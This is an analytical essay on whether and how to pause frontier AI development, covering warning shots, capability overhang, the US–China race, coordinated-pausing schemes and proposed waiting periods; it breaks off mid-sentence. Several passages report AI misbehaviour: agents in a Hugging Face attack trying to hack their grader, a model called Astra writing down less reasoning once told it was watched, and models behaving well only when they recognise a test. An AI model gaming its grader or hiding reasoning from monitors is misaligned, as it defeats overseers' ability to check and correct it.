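Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

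Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the superintelligence ban described above, which would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would stop development of the systems it covers until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Because these conditions are administrative, officials could allow work to resume once the rules existed, even if researchers had not solved the underlying safety problems. The bill is still in committee.

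Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a bipartisan group of House members then launched an AI safety caucus, partly to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees opportunities for legislation where both parties are interested, but considers its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president. On December 4, the Associated Press still found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

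More than four months after the disclosure, the attack had helped to produce talks, promises and draft laws, but no binding federal limit on frontier development. Even these results are hard to attribute to the attack alone, because the same period included the employees' letter, Amodei's essay and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that everyone could die. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question did not separate fear of losing control from anger about electricity bills. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but without an earlier figure for comparison, the result does not show whether the attack changed public opinion.

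Supporters of waiting can answer that the attack was too small. No one was hurt, and AI Impacts, a research project, records one definition under which a warning shot must be a global catastrophe. This answer defends the prediction, but it means waiting for mass harm. It also makes the prediction hard to test, because any incident that fails to move governments can be dismissed afterwards as not a real warning. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls the usual definition circular: "I will be convinced of a risk by an event which convinces me".

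Others deny that people must die before governments will act. *Warning shots*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians could wait for most disasters to happen because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first explosion. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because governments responded by building the bomb, and although the United States and the Soviet Union both said after the war that they wanted complete disarmament, they never agreed on the details.

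### Why a crisis may be a poor trigger

The most serious objection to waiting is that people may not survive the first major crisis. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares co-wrote, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and leave people time to respond. Any survivable disaster would probably come from a much weaker system. This argument depends on a sharp jump in ability between systems that can do limited harm and systems that nobody can stop. If abilities grow more evenly, serious but survivable accidents are more likely. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that such accidents can occur, but not that one will occur at every later level of danger.

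People may survive an AI disaster without recognizing that AI caused it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a pandemic that someone creates with an AI model's help. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with AI's help might carry no sign of it. The company that runs the model might have deleted the relevant conversations or might prefer to hide them. Chernobyl was harder to hide. The Soviet government tried, but workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation within two days. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. If the company had been more secretive or the victim less watchful, the cause might have remained unknown.

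People could also identify AI as the cause of a crisis and still conclude that its development should continue. After a pandemic or a wave of hacking, AI companies could argue that society needs better AI to defend itself. Anthropic made this argument in 2025 when it disclosed that attackers had used its Claude models to carry out most of a hacking campaign. It said the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for cyber defence. That may well be true, but it is a reason to continue rather than halt. Repeated smaller attacks could also make a halt less likely if the public gets used to them and no single attack seems to demand action.

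Between rivals, a warning may even speed up the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two sides competing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. A disaster would cost both of them an amount *D*, whichever side caused it. In simplified form, suppose a side avoids disaster with probability *p*(self) if it builds the system first, and expects its rival to do so with probability *p*(rival). Fear of disaster then adds this much to the advantage of winning:

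*D* × (*p*(self) − *p*(rival))

If the side considers both equally careful, the term is zero, so a warning shot that makes disaster look worse raises *D* without changing the incentive to race. If the side trusts itself more, the warning shot increases that incentive. With invented probabilities of 90% and 80%, doubling *D* from 100 to 200 doubles this part of the advantage from 10 to 20.

The model assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing, and it includes only two choices, leading and following. An agreement that neither side will build the system would be a third. Even in the model, a severe enough shock could lead to new liability rules that change the incentives. Its central assumption about trust is realistic, though, since American leaders who warn about AI also warn about a Chinese lead. So far there is little sign that the Hugging Face attack itself sped up the race.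 Washington did restrict Chinese developers' remote access to advanced chips in November, but a spying scandal at Nvidia had already increased the pressure for such controls.

### Events set the date, preparation sets the terms

Many people accept part of the case for waiting but not its conclusion. They think the timing of government action will probably depend on a crisis, but that what governments do will depend on earlier preparation. If they are right, a prepared emergency stop is a more realistic aim than a planned pause. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, expects fatal mistakes by military AI to recur until a catastrophic error forces a change, and concludes that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

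The US–China incident channel is a small example of such preparation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency occurs. A telephone line does not slow AI development, but the two governments could discuss a joint stop much sooner if they had already agreed what counts as an incident and who should answer.

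Preparation can also backfire. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American government overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. The If Anyone Builds It website points out that some officials had wanted to do so beforehand, and cites this as a hopeful precedent because politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. But the precedent also suggests that in a crisis, governments may adopt the plan that is ready even if it does not fit what happened, so a single all-purpose plan for halting AI would be dangerous. Several narrower plans, for a stolen model, a rogue agent or an AI-assisted pathogen, would make this mistake less likely.

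Governments were most successful at preparing early and acting on later knowledge when they protected the ozone layer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying it, and for a decade the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation. When researchers discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN Environment Programme already had an institutional framework, and the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. According to The Option Space, they designed it to start with limited controls and strengthen them over time, so they did not have to know every necessary rule at the start. They have since phased out 98% of the chemicals compared with 1990 levels.

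## The case that a deliberate pause would do harm

Some people oppose a deliberate pause because they think it would make a catastrophe more likely. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early and full case for this view in her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, written for an online debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous. Belrose argued that a pause would weaken safety research, cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, and push development into illegal labs and countries with looser rules. She also warned against judging the idea by the pause its advocates would design, because she thought governments would adopt one that left out important countries, ignored computer chips and ended haphazardly.

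Some of her premises are less plausible now, but critics in 2026 still make most of her arguments. Smaller AI companies have added that a pause would protect the largest ones. How serious each harm would be depends on what the pause stops, whom it binds and how it ends.

### Capability overhang

A ban on large training runs builds up a capability overhang because it doesn't stop other sources of progress. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, by Scott Alexander, explains why it is dangerous to release these gains all at once. Gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in fairly simple systems first, whereas a sudden jump could leave them with a system much more powerful than any they have seen.

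Estimates from Epoch AI give a rough idea of the size of the jump. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result about 3-fold a year. The product of the two is the growth in "effective compute". If *c* is the yearly growth in computing power, *e* the yearly growth in efficiency and *t* the length of the ban in years, the largest possible jump at the restart is:

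(*c* × *e*)ᵗ

Banning only large training runs for one year therefore leaves a jump of up to 5 × 3 = 15-fold. Freezing the chip supply as well sets *c* to 1 and reduces the jump to 3-fold. If algorithmic research also stops, nothing accumulates. Epoch later estimated that efficiency improves about 6-fold a year, which doubles the first two results.

| What stops for one year | Largest jump if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Largest jump if it grows 6-fold a year |
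|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 15-fold | 30-fold |
| Large training runs and growth in the chip supply | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| Both of these and algorithmic research | None | None |

The jump compounds with time. At 15-fold a year, a six-month ban leaves about 4-fold and a two-year ban leaves 225-fold.

Without the ban, developers would have reached the 15-fold level by the end of the year anyway, so the jump only returns them to the old trend. The danger is how quickly it happens. A model with 15 times the effective compute is also not 15 times as capable, because, as Belrose herself points out, the returns to computing power diminish fairly sharply.

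Developers would probably not achieve the full jump either. By Belrose's figure, chips' performance for their price doubles every 2.5 years, or grows about 1.3-fold a year. Most of the 5-fold growth must therefore come from companies buying more chips and using more of them in each run. A company that cannot train a new model has less reason to expand its stock of chips so quickly, and investors have less reason to fund the expansion. If spending stayed flat, a one-year ban would leave a jump of about 4-fold (1.3 × 3).

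Companies also need chips to serve their customers. If customers used all the available chips during a ban, developers would have to take some back or wait for more before training a much larger model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the AI boom since 2022 to an earlier overhang, the huge chip industry and vast amounts of digital text that already existed when ChatGPT appeared. It predicts that some of these advantages will eventually run out.

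The part of the jump that comes from algorithms is harder to remove. A ban might slow algorithmic research by preventing tests on very large models, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It catalogued past innovations and calculated what share of them researchers could still have discovered under various limits, although future innovations might require larger experiments. AI's growing role in research could also speed up algorithmic progress. If the pace doubled, a 3-fold gain each year would become 9-fold.

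There are few historical precedents for a jump of this kind. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* answers "No", though the discussion mentions two partial exceptions, land speed records and perhaps the US navy between the world wars. This is only modestly reassuring, because an AI developer can put a new stock of chips to use much faster than a shipyard can turn steel into ships.

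Anthropic's delayed pretraining run shows how much time a developer can recover when it stops only one kind of work. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale work would make up for part of the six-week delay, but far from all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the model used by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both claims could be true, because Anthropic's next model could arrive weeks late while dangerous capabilities arrive almost on time. If Lifland is right, a pause this narrow creates little overhang but also barely delays dangerous capabilities.

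Overhang may not increase the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during which researchers learn nothing. It separates the danger of holding a model at a given level of capability from the danger of moving up to the next level. The pause adds risk because the developer holds its current model for longer. But computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the developer then spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. In the model, these two effects cancel out if the pause begins 12.8 months into the takeoff, the period of rapid progress towards very capable AI. A later pause raises the risk, while an earlier one lowers it.

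This result assumes that the monthly danger of moving up is proportional to speed. Moving twice as fast is then twice as dangerous per month but takes half as many months, so the total danger stays the same. If the monthly danger grew with the square of the speed, moving twice as fast would quadruple it and double the total. Nobody has measured this relationship. Belrose would expect danger to rise steeply with speed, because she attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps, which leave people too little time to notice and correct mistakes.

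One remedy for the overhang is to limit how quickly training resumes after a pause, for example by capping how far each training run may exceed the last. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule, and notes that even if the pause were phased out, the hardware legally available for training would improve faster than it would have without a pause. A cap on computing power would also have to tighten as algorithms improve. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports another proposal, under which factories would spend about ten years making only chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. The overhang objection thus applies mainly to a ban that covers only training and ends all at once.

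### Losing ground to less careful developers

A developer that pauses loses ground to its rivals, so it matters who obeys. Alexander expects the companies most concerned about safety to be the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause would mainly hold back the careful ones. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to take jobs with companies in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely, while governments in those countries invested heavily to get ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

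The size of the American lead determines how serious this problem is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind, and suggests adding two months because American companies often use their best models internally long before releasing them. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs make up roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

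Since 16-fold is four doublings, each doubling of computing power is worth just over three months, so American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead. If they held finished models back from release for six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to copy them, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

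Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, reaches a similar conclusion. He estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. A lab with that advantage could match its rival's research speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. Parrack also argues that a lead is worth little if China can steal the models, and that a slowdown would give American labs time to protect them.

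The estimates of computing power differ partly because they count different things, and all of them could change if China obtained more chips. They also describe a slowdown in which research continues, whereas a complete stop would use up the lead faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone and finds that the follower overtakes it after about 12 months. But the model is calibrated so that the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so this result mostly restates an assumption.

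Supporters of a pause usually want other countries to join. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this point and estimates that most concrete safety demands would affect the race by only 1–2%. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has called for a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models. Lifland would pause before negotiating, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

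Amodei rejects a pause partly because of competition with authoritarian states. He wants any slowdown combined with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and with better protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei should say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show how much of his objection depends on China. Someone who would reject even a universal pause must have other reasons, such as AI's benefits or a belief that developers can already build it safely.

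Even a universal pause would have to deal with secret work. Belrose imagined illegal labs renting computers abroad, and legal ones exploiting loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI training is easier to hide than nuclear facilities, according to GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості*, a Ukrainian report. A country could also prepare quietly during a pause and restart without warning, as the Soviet Union did when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. But a hidden lab would have fewer chips and staff than an open one, and no new American models to copy. It would be most dangerous if the pause lasted long enough for it to catch up despite these limits.

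### Safety research without new models

Belrose argued that a pause would hamper safety research because engineers usually learn by trying an idea on a real system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. During a pause, researchers could test ideas only on existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 and weaker ones. She cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a warning. Researchers then had no general-purpose system to study, and she thought their theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments had contributed very little.

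That history shows how slowly researchers learn when they have no suitable models, but it is weaker evidence about researchers who have suitable models and must wait for the next ones. Amodei thinks researchers now have such models, and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". For example, researchers don't need to build anything more capable to investigate why the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hack the system that graded them.

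Events since 2023 also suggest that Belrose was too optimistic about how well researchers understood their models. She thought GPT-4 could hardly be better aligned. She also argued that training would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to harm people, because the training algorithm can adjust every connection inside a model. Rodriguez (2026) describes a problem with this argument in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. When testers told OpenAI's Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. Training corrects a fault only if the fault affects the score, so a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could keep its faults. This gives researchers plenty to study during a pause, though it doesn't prove that Astra has a hidden plan.

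Safety research may be limited more by a shortage of people than by a shortage of new models. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who believed that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on the alignment and control of self-improving AI. He suggested removing every known opportunity to cheat from an earlier generation's training tasks, then training a model on them to see whether it still learned to cheat. A pause could free staff for such work. Anthropic says its pretraining delay helped it move more people to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times.

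A badly drafted pause could also obstruct safety research. A ban on all training would prevent Shavit's experiment, which involves training a model, though not a more capable one. An exemption for safety work would solve this problem, but someone would have to decide what qualifies. Belrose feared that government approval would slow safety research much as drug regulation slows medical research. Letting companies decide for themselves would leave the same loophole as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

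Belrose is still right that researchers cannot fix a fault that no existing model has. They will probably learn less from each extra month with the same models, although nobody knows whether this decline would start after months or years. Several pauses, each after a new level of capability, would therefore help safety research more than a single long one, provided each lasted long enough for researchers to act on what they found.

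### Locking in the largest companies

Smaller AI companies' objection became prominent when the heads of the largest ones endorsed a slowdown. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models says an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that companies shut out of the market would have to sell themselves to a larger rival or close. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

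Bellamy has a commercial interest of his own, but his argument is sound if every developer must stop where it is. His institute would then remain six months behind throughout the freeze. A ceiling on capability would instead let developers below it continue, so his institute might reach it in about six months and compete on price and service. The largest companies would keep their customers, money and computing power, but lose the advantage of a better model.

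A pause that freezes developers' positions would keep rivals behind, while a ceiling on how far developers can go would let less careful ones catch up. A pause cannot both keep a rival permanently behind and let that rival overtake, so critics who make both objections need to specify which developers it would bind and whether it would freeze their positions or only set a ceiling.

The AI market is also concentrated without a pause. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic already dominate frontier progress and that others will struggle to catch up. Second Thoughts counted only five companies able to pay for a cutting-edge model, and judged that three of them were getting little for their money. If AI takes over most AI research, the company with the best model may pull further ahead. This trend could concentrate power more than a pause would, so a pause should be judged against it.

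A pause could also let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favor. Regulators need those companies' knowledge to write technical thresholds, and the companies know which thresholds would hurt their competitors. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, proposes an industry consortium with narrow exemptions from antitrust law. It would share safety practices, pay for independent testing and enforce coordinated delays. It could be set up faster than a new agency, but it would give the largest companies a central role in regulating themselves. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects specifically to a "privately coordinated" slowdown. If a public body set the thresholds and published its reasons, smaller companies could at least challenge them.

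### Pauses that never end

Belrose opposed even a worldwide pause, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny more likely. The power those institutions would need depends largely on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training it would take about 11,000 chips after two years and about 400 after five, even if chips did not improve. Inspectors could begin by watching a few huge data centres, but would later have to watch thousands of small ones. A long pause would therefore require increasingly intrusive surveillance unless it also stopped algorithmic research, which would mean policing what people study and publish.

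Politics could make a pause last too long or end too abruptly. Belrose predicted a culture war over when to lift it, with little connection to the state of safety research. If opponents of AI won, the pause could continue long after it had served its purpose and deprive people of medical and other benefits. She also expected progress in other countries to create pressure to lift it as soon as possible, which would make a gradual restart difficult.

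Supporters of slowing down disagree about when normal development should resume. Dean Ball, in a post that thezvi quotes, says he and most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very low. He wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Researchers might never reach that confidence. Lifland could consistently reply that nobody should build such systems in that case, but his pause could then become a permanent ban.

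Legislators can influence how long a pause lasts by deciding in advance what happens if they later fail to agree. A pause that expires unless they renew it is more likely to end too soon, while one that continues until developers prove their systems safe is more likely to last too long. An expiry date also limits how long the enforcement powers last, which partly addresses Belrose's fear of tyranny, although governments sometimes renew emergency powers out of habit.

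### Support spent on a false alarm

A planned pause begins before a disaster has happened, so opponents can always say it was unnecessary. If governments had imposed the six-month pause requested in the 2023 open letter, researchers would have gained little, according to Amodei, and opponents could have cited the wasted months against every later proposal. Alexander reports that none of the participants in the debate Belrose wrote for would defend such a simple pause, though many had signed the letter.

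Warnings alone can provoke this reaction. Tech Trenches treats Anthropic's 2026 proposals as a repeat of what AI companies have been saying since 2019. There is little evidence, however, that most people have lost patience. AI companies' employees still signed a new letter in 2026 after the one in 2023, and most Americans still think AI is moving too fast. But the 2023 letter led to no general halt, so the public lost almost nothing. A real pause that hurt the economy and revealed no danger could do much more damage to later proposals.

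It may also be impossible to know whether an alarm was false, because a pause that prevents an accident can look exactly like an unnecessary one. A trigger based on a measured capability helps, because people can check afterwards whether the model really had it. A mistaken pause also does less harm if it is short. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones. But pauses too small to achieve much may convince the public that they are only for show.

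### Which harms a crisis halt would share

Some of these harms come specifically from acting before a crisis, but others would follow from almost any halt, including one forced by an accident.

| Harm | Would a crisis halt avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Support spent on a false alarm | Mostly. The incident has already revealed a danger, although people may misjudge its cause or size. |
| Companies shaping the rules in advance | Partly. They have less time to lobby, but officials in a hurry depend more on their expertise. |
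| Largest companies locked in | No. An improvised freeze is likely to stop every developer where it is. |
| Capability overhang | No. The jump depends on what stops and for how long. |
| Loss of the lead | No, unless the same incident persuades rivals to stop. |
| Obstructed safety research | No. A hasty ban is more likely to cover safety experiments by mistake. |
| No clear end | No. People must agree on a restart condition after the halt has begun. |

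A crisis halt could worsen several of the harms it shares with a planned pause. It would probably come later, when models are more capable, so a jump of the same size would start from a more dangerous level. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, only late pauses raise the risk. A company that stops after its own accident may also stop alone. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing down while Meta sped up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Parrack notes that forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have already delayed at least one frontier lab, OpenAI, by weeks to months. A lab that races ahead until a crisis stops it can therefore lose its lead too.

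Even so, opponents of planned pauses can reasonably reply that a crisis halt causes these harms only if a crisis occurs, whereas a planned pause causes them whenever its trigger is met. Suppose both kinds of halt would do the same amount of harm, *H*, and that without a planned pause the probability of a crisis halt is *q*. The expected harm from the halt itself is then *q* × *H* for waiting and *H* for a planned pause that is certain to go ahead. If *q* is 50%, then to be no worse than waiting, the planned pause must either do at most half as much harm as the crisis halt or make up the difference by preventing disasters.

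## How a prepared pause would work and be checked

The harm a pause does depends largely on its design. Researchers, AI companies and campaigners have published designs ranging from a two-week wait inside one company to a treaty that could last decades. Each has to settle the same five questions, including what triggers the pause and what allows work to resume. Most are more detailed about what should stop than about what would allow a restart.

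A pause that begins early can also rely on simpler tools than one that begins late. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes between restricting training, post-training (further training of an existing model) and inference (running a finished model). If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on training new ones does little, and authorities have to control how people run the existing one.

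### Pausing after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, set out what AI companies could do when a test reveals a dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and any similar models. The developer also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
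3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

This is a planned pause, although nobody can know its date in advance. Developers stop only when a model fails a test, and they repeat the steps after each new failure. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold higher than the danger threshold, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. Otherwise a developer could adjust the model until it barely passed and then resume.

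In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that leading AI companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the scheme doesn't define what score counts as a failure or what makes two models "similar". The failing score has to be high enough to make pauses rare and low enough to catch a dangerous model. If "similar" is defined narrowly, a rival could continue with a slightly different design, but if it is defined broadly, a single failure could stop the whole industry.

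Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which give the power to decide to different people.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody formally, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, who can claim contractual penalties | The developers together |
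| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett regard voluntary pausing as a stopgap because it is the easiest version both to start and to ignore. A pausing agreement is legally binding, but a company with a profitable new model could break it and pay the penalty unless the penalty were very large. They find the mutual auditor especially promising, though in 2023 they knew of only one organisation able to act as one, ARC Evals (now METR). They think the law should eventually require pauses.

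A shared auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone, but its mistakes would affect everyone. Several auditors might find more kinds of fault, though they would struggle to agree on a common threshold. A developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, while a leader might trigger one dishonestly to delay its rivals. Alaga and Schuett would guard against manipulation with transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers.

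Developers could also train models to pass the tests without making them any safer. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some of the questions secret. They also need to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company later uses, which they could do by comparing digital fingerprints of the two. OpenAI's documentation showed that the version of GPT-4 it released differed from the version auditors had examined. These measures don't solve the newer problem of models that recognise a test and behave well for that reason.

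### The antitrust problem

Rival companies that agree to stop developing a product may break competition law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Even talking to a rival about plans to pause could be unlawful.

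Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Each company could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others. A company that found a dangerous capability could warn its rivals about the danger without saying what it planned to do next, or it could tell an auditor, who would notify the rivals. They also say companies should avoid sharing commercially sensitive information, limiting prices or output in ways that bring them profit, or punishing developers that stay out. But Alaga and Schuett are not antitrust lawyers, and they warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence if a scheme harms competition.

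Companies that agree to pause together risk antitrust suits, and consumers have already sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. Governments have granted antitrust exemptions in other industries on matters of public importance, and could do the same for AI safety. A company could also ask competition authorities for guidance, but it would need their answer before an emergency. Without that guidance, its lawyers may advise its executives not to call their rivals when a joint halt would be most useful.

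### A wait between one model and the next

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, describes a waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026. Once a company completed a much more capable model, it could not use that model to advance the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days. Safety work would be exempt. Work would resume when the time ran out unless a qualified government agency extended the wait. The rule would apply only to frontier companies, and the law would require them to comply, as it does in aviation and medicine.

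Amodei aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. Staff could continue research with older models during the wait. How much the wait slowed a company would therefore depend on how much better the new model was at research.

Suppose a lab finishes a new model every four months, or 120 days, and each model makes research *s* times as fast as the one before. During a wait of *w* days, the lab does work that it could have done in *w*/*s* days with the new model. The delay is the difference:

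*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays the next model by 20 days. The delay is the full 60 days only if the lab can make no progress without the new model. The days in the table start from the completion of the first model.

| Model finished | No wait | 60-day wait, research 1.5 times as fast with each model | 60-day wait, no progress without the new model |
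|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Day 120 | Day 140 | Day 180 |
| Third | Day 240 | Day 280 | Day 360 |
| Fourth | Day 360 | Day 420 | Day 540 |

In the middle case, each cycle becomes about 17% longer. Anthropic's 14-day trial would add fewer than five days, or about 4%. Actual delays would probably be smaller, because a better research assistant does not speed up a training run that needs months on a fixed number of chips. A lab could also schedule such a run for the waiting period.

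The wait would matter much more if AI took over most of the research. Suppose each model made research ten times as fast and the cycle had shrunk to 30 days. A 60-day wait would then add 54 days, nearly tripling the cycle, and a 14-day wait would lengthen it to about 43 days. A fixed wait suits a rule written in advance because it is a mild restriction now but would be a severe one under the conditions Amodei fears. According to The Straits Times, he argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

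Legislators would have to define a "much more capable" model carefully, or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* from Actualno. The version numbers suggest updates rather than a new generation, and a law would have to specify whether such updates start a new wait.

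The exemption for safety work is also difficult to define, because some safety techniques make models more capable. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Alaga and Schuett would limit the data and computing power available for safety research during a pause, and set a maximum acceptable gain in capability. Anthropic's trial could test such rules, though according to Diario TI, Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

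Some critics want much more than a wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Their objection is correct if safety research cannot keep up even at the slower pace, because a wait only delays a dangerous model.

### Thresholds and what they measure

Amodei would add a condition with no time limit. Regulators could block the training or use of a model that had passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, but Amodei proposes no values.

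He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power because they are closer to the actual danger, but they are harder to apply in advance. A developer can calculate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, but can learn what the model can do only by testing it. To stop training at a threshold, someone would have to test the unfinished model at intervals, and its capabilities could jump well past the threshold between two tests.

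Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) on the same day that Amodei published his proposals. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if developers align it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first of these tests to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. That is a sensible starting point, because other tests are harder to trust if nobody can monitor the model.

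OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the tester records the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

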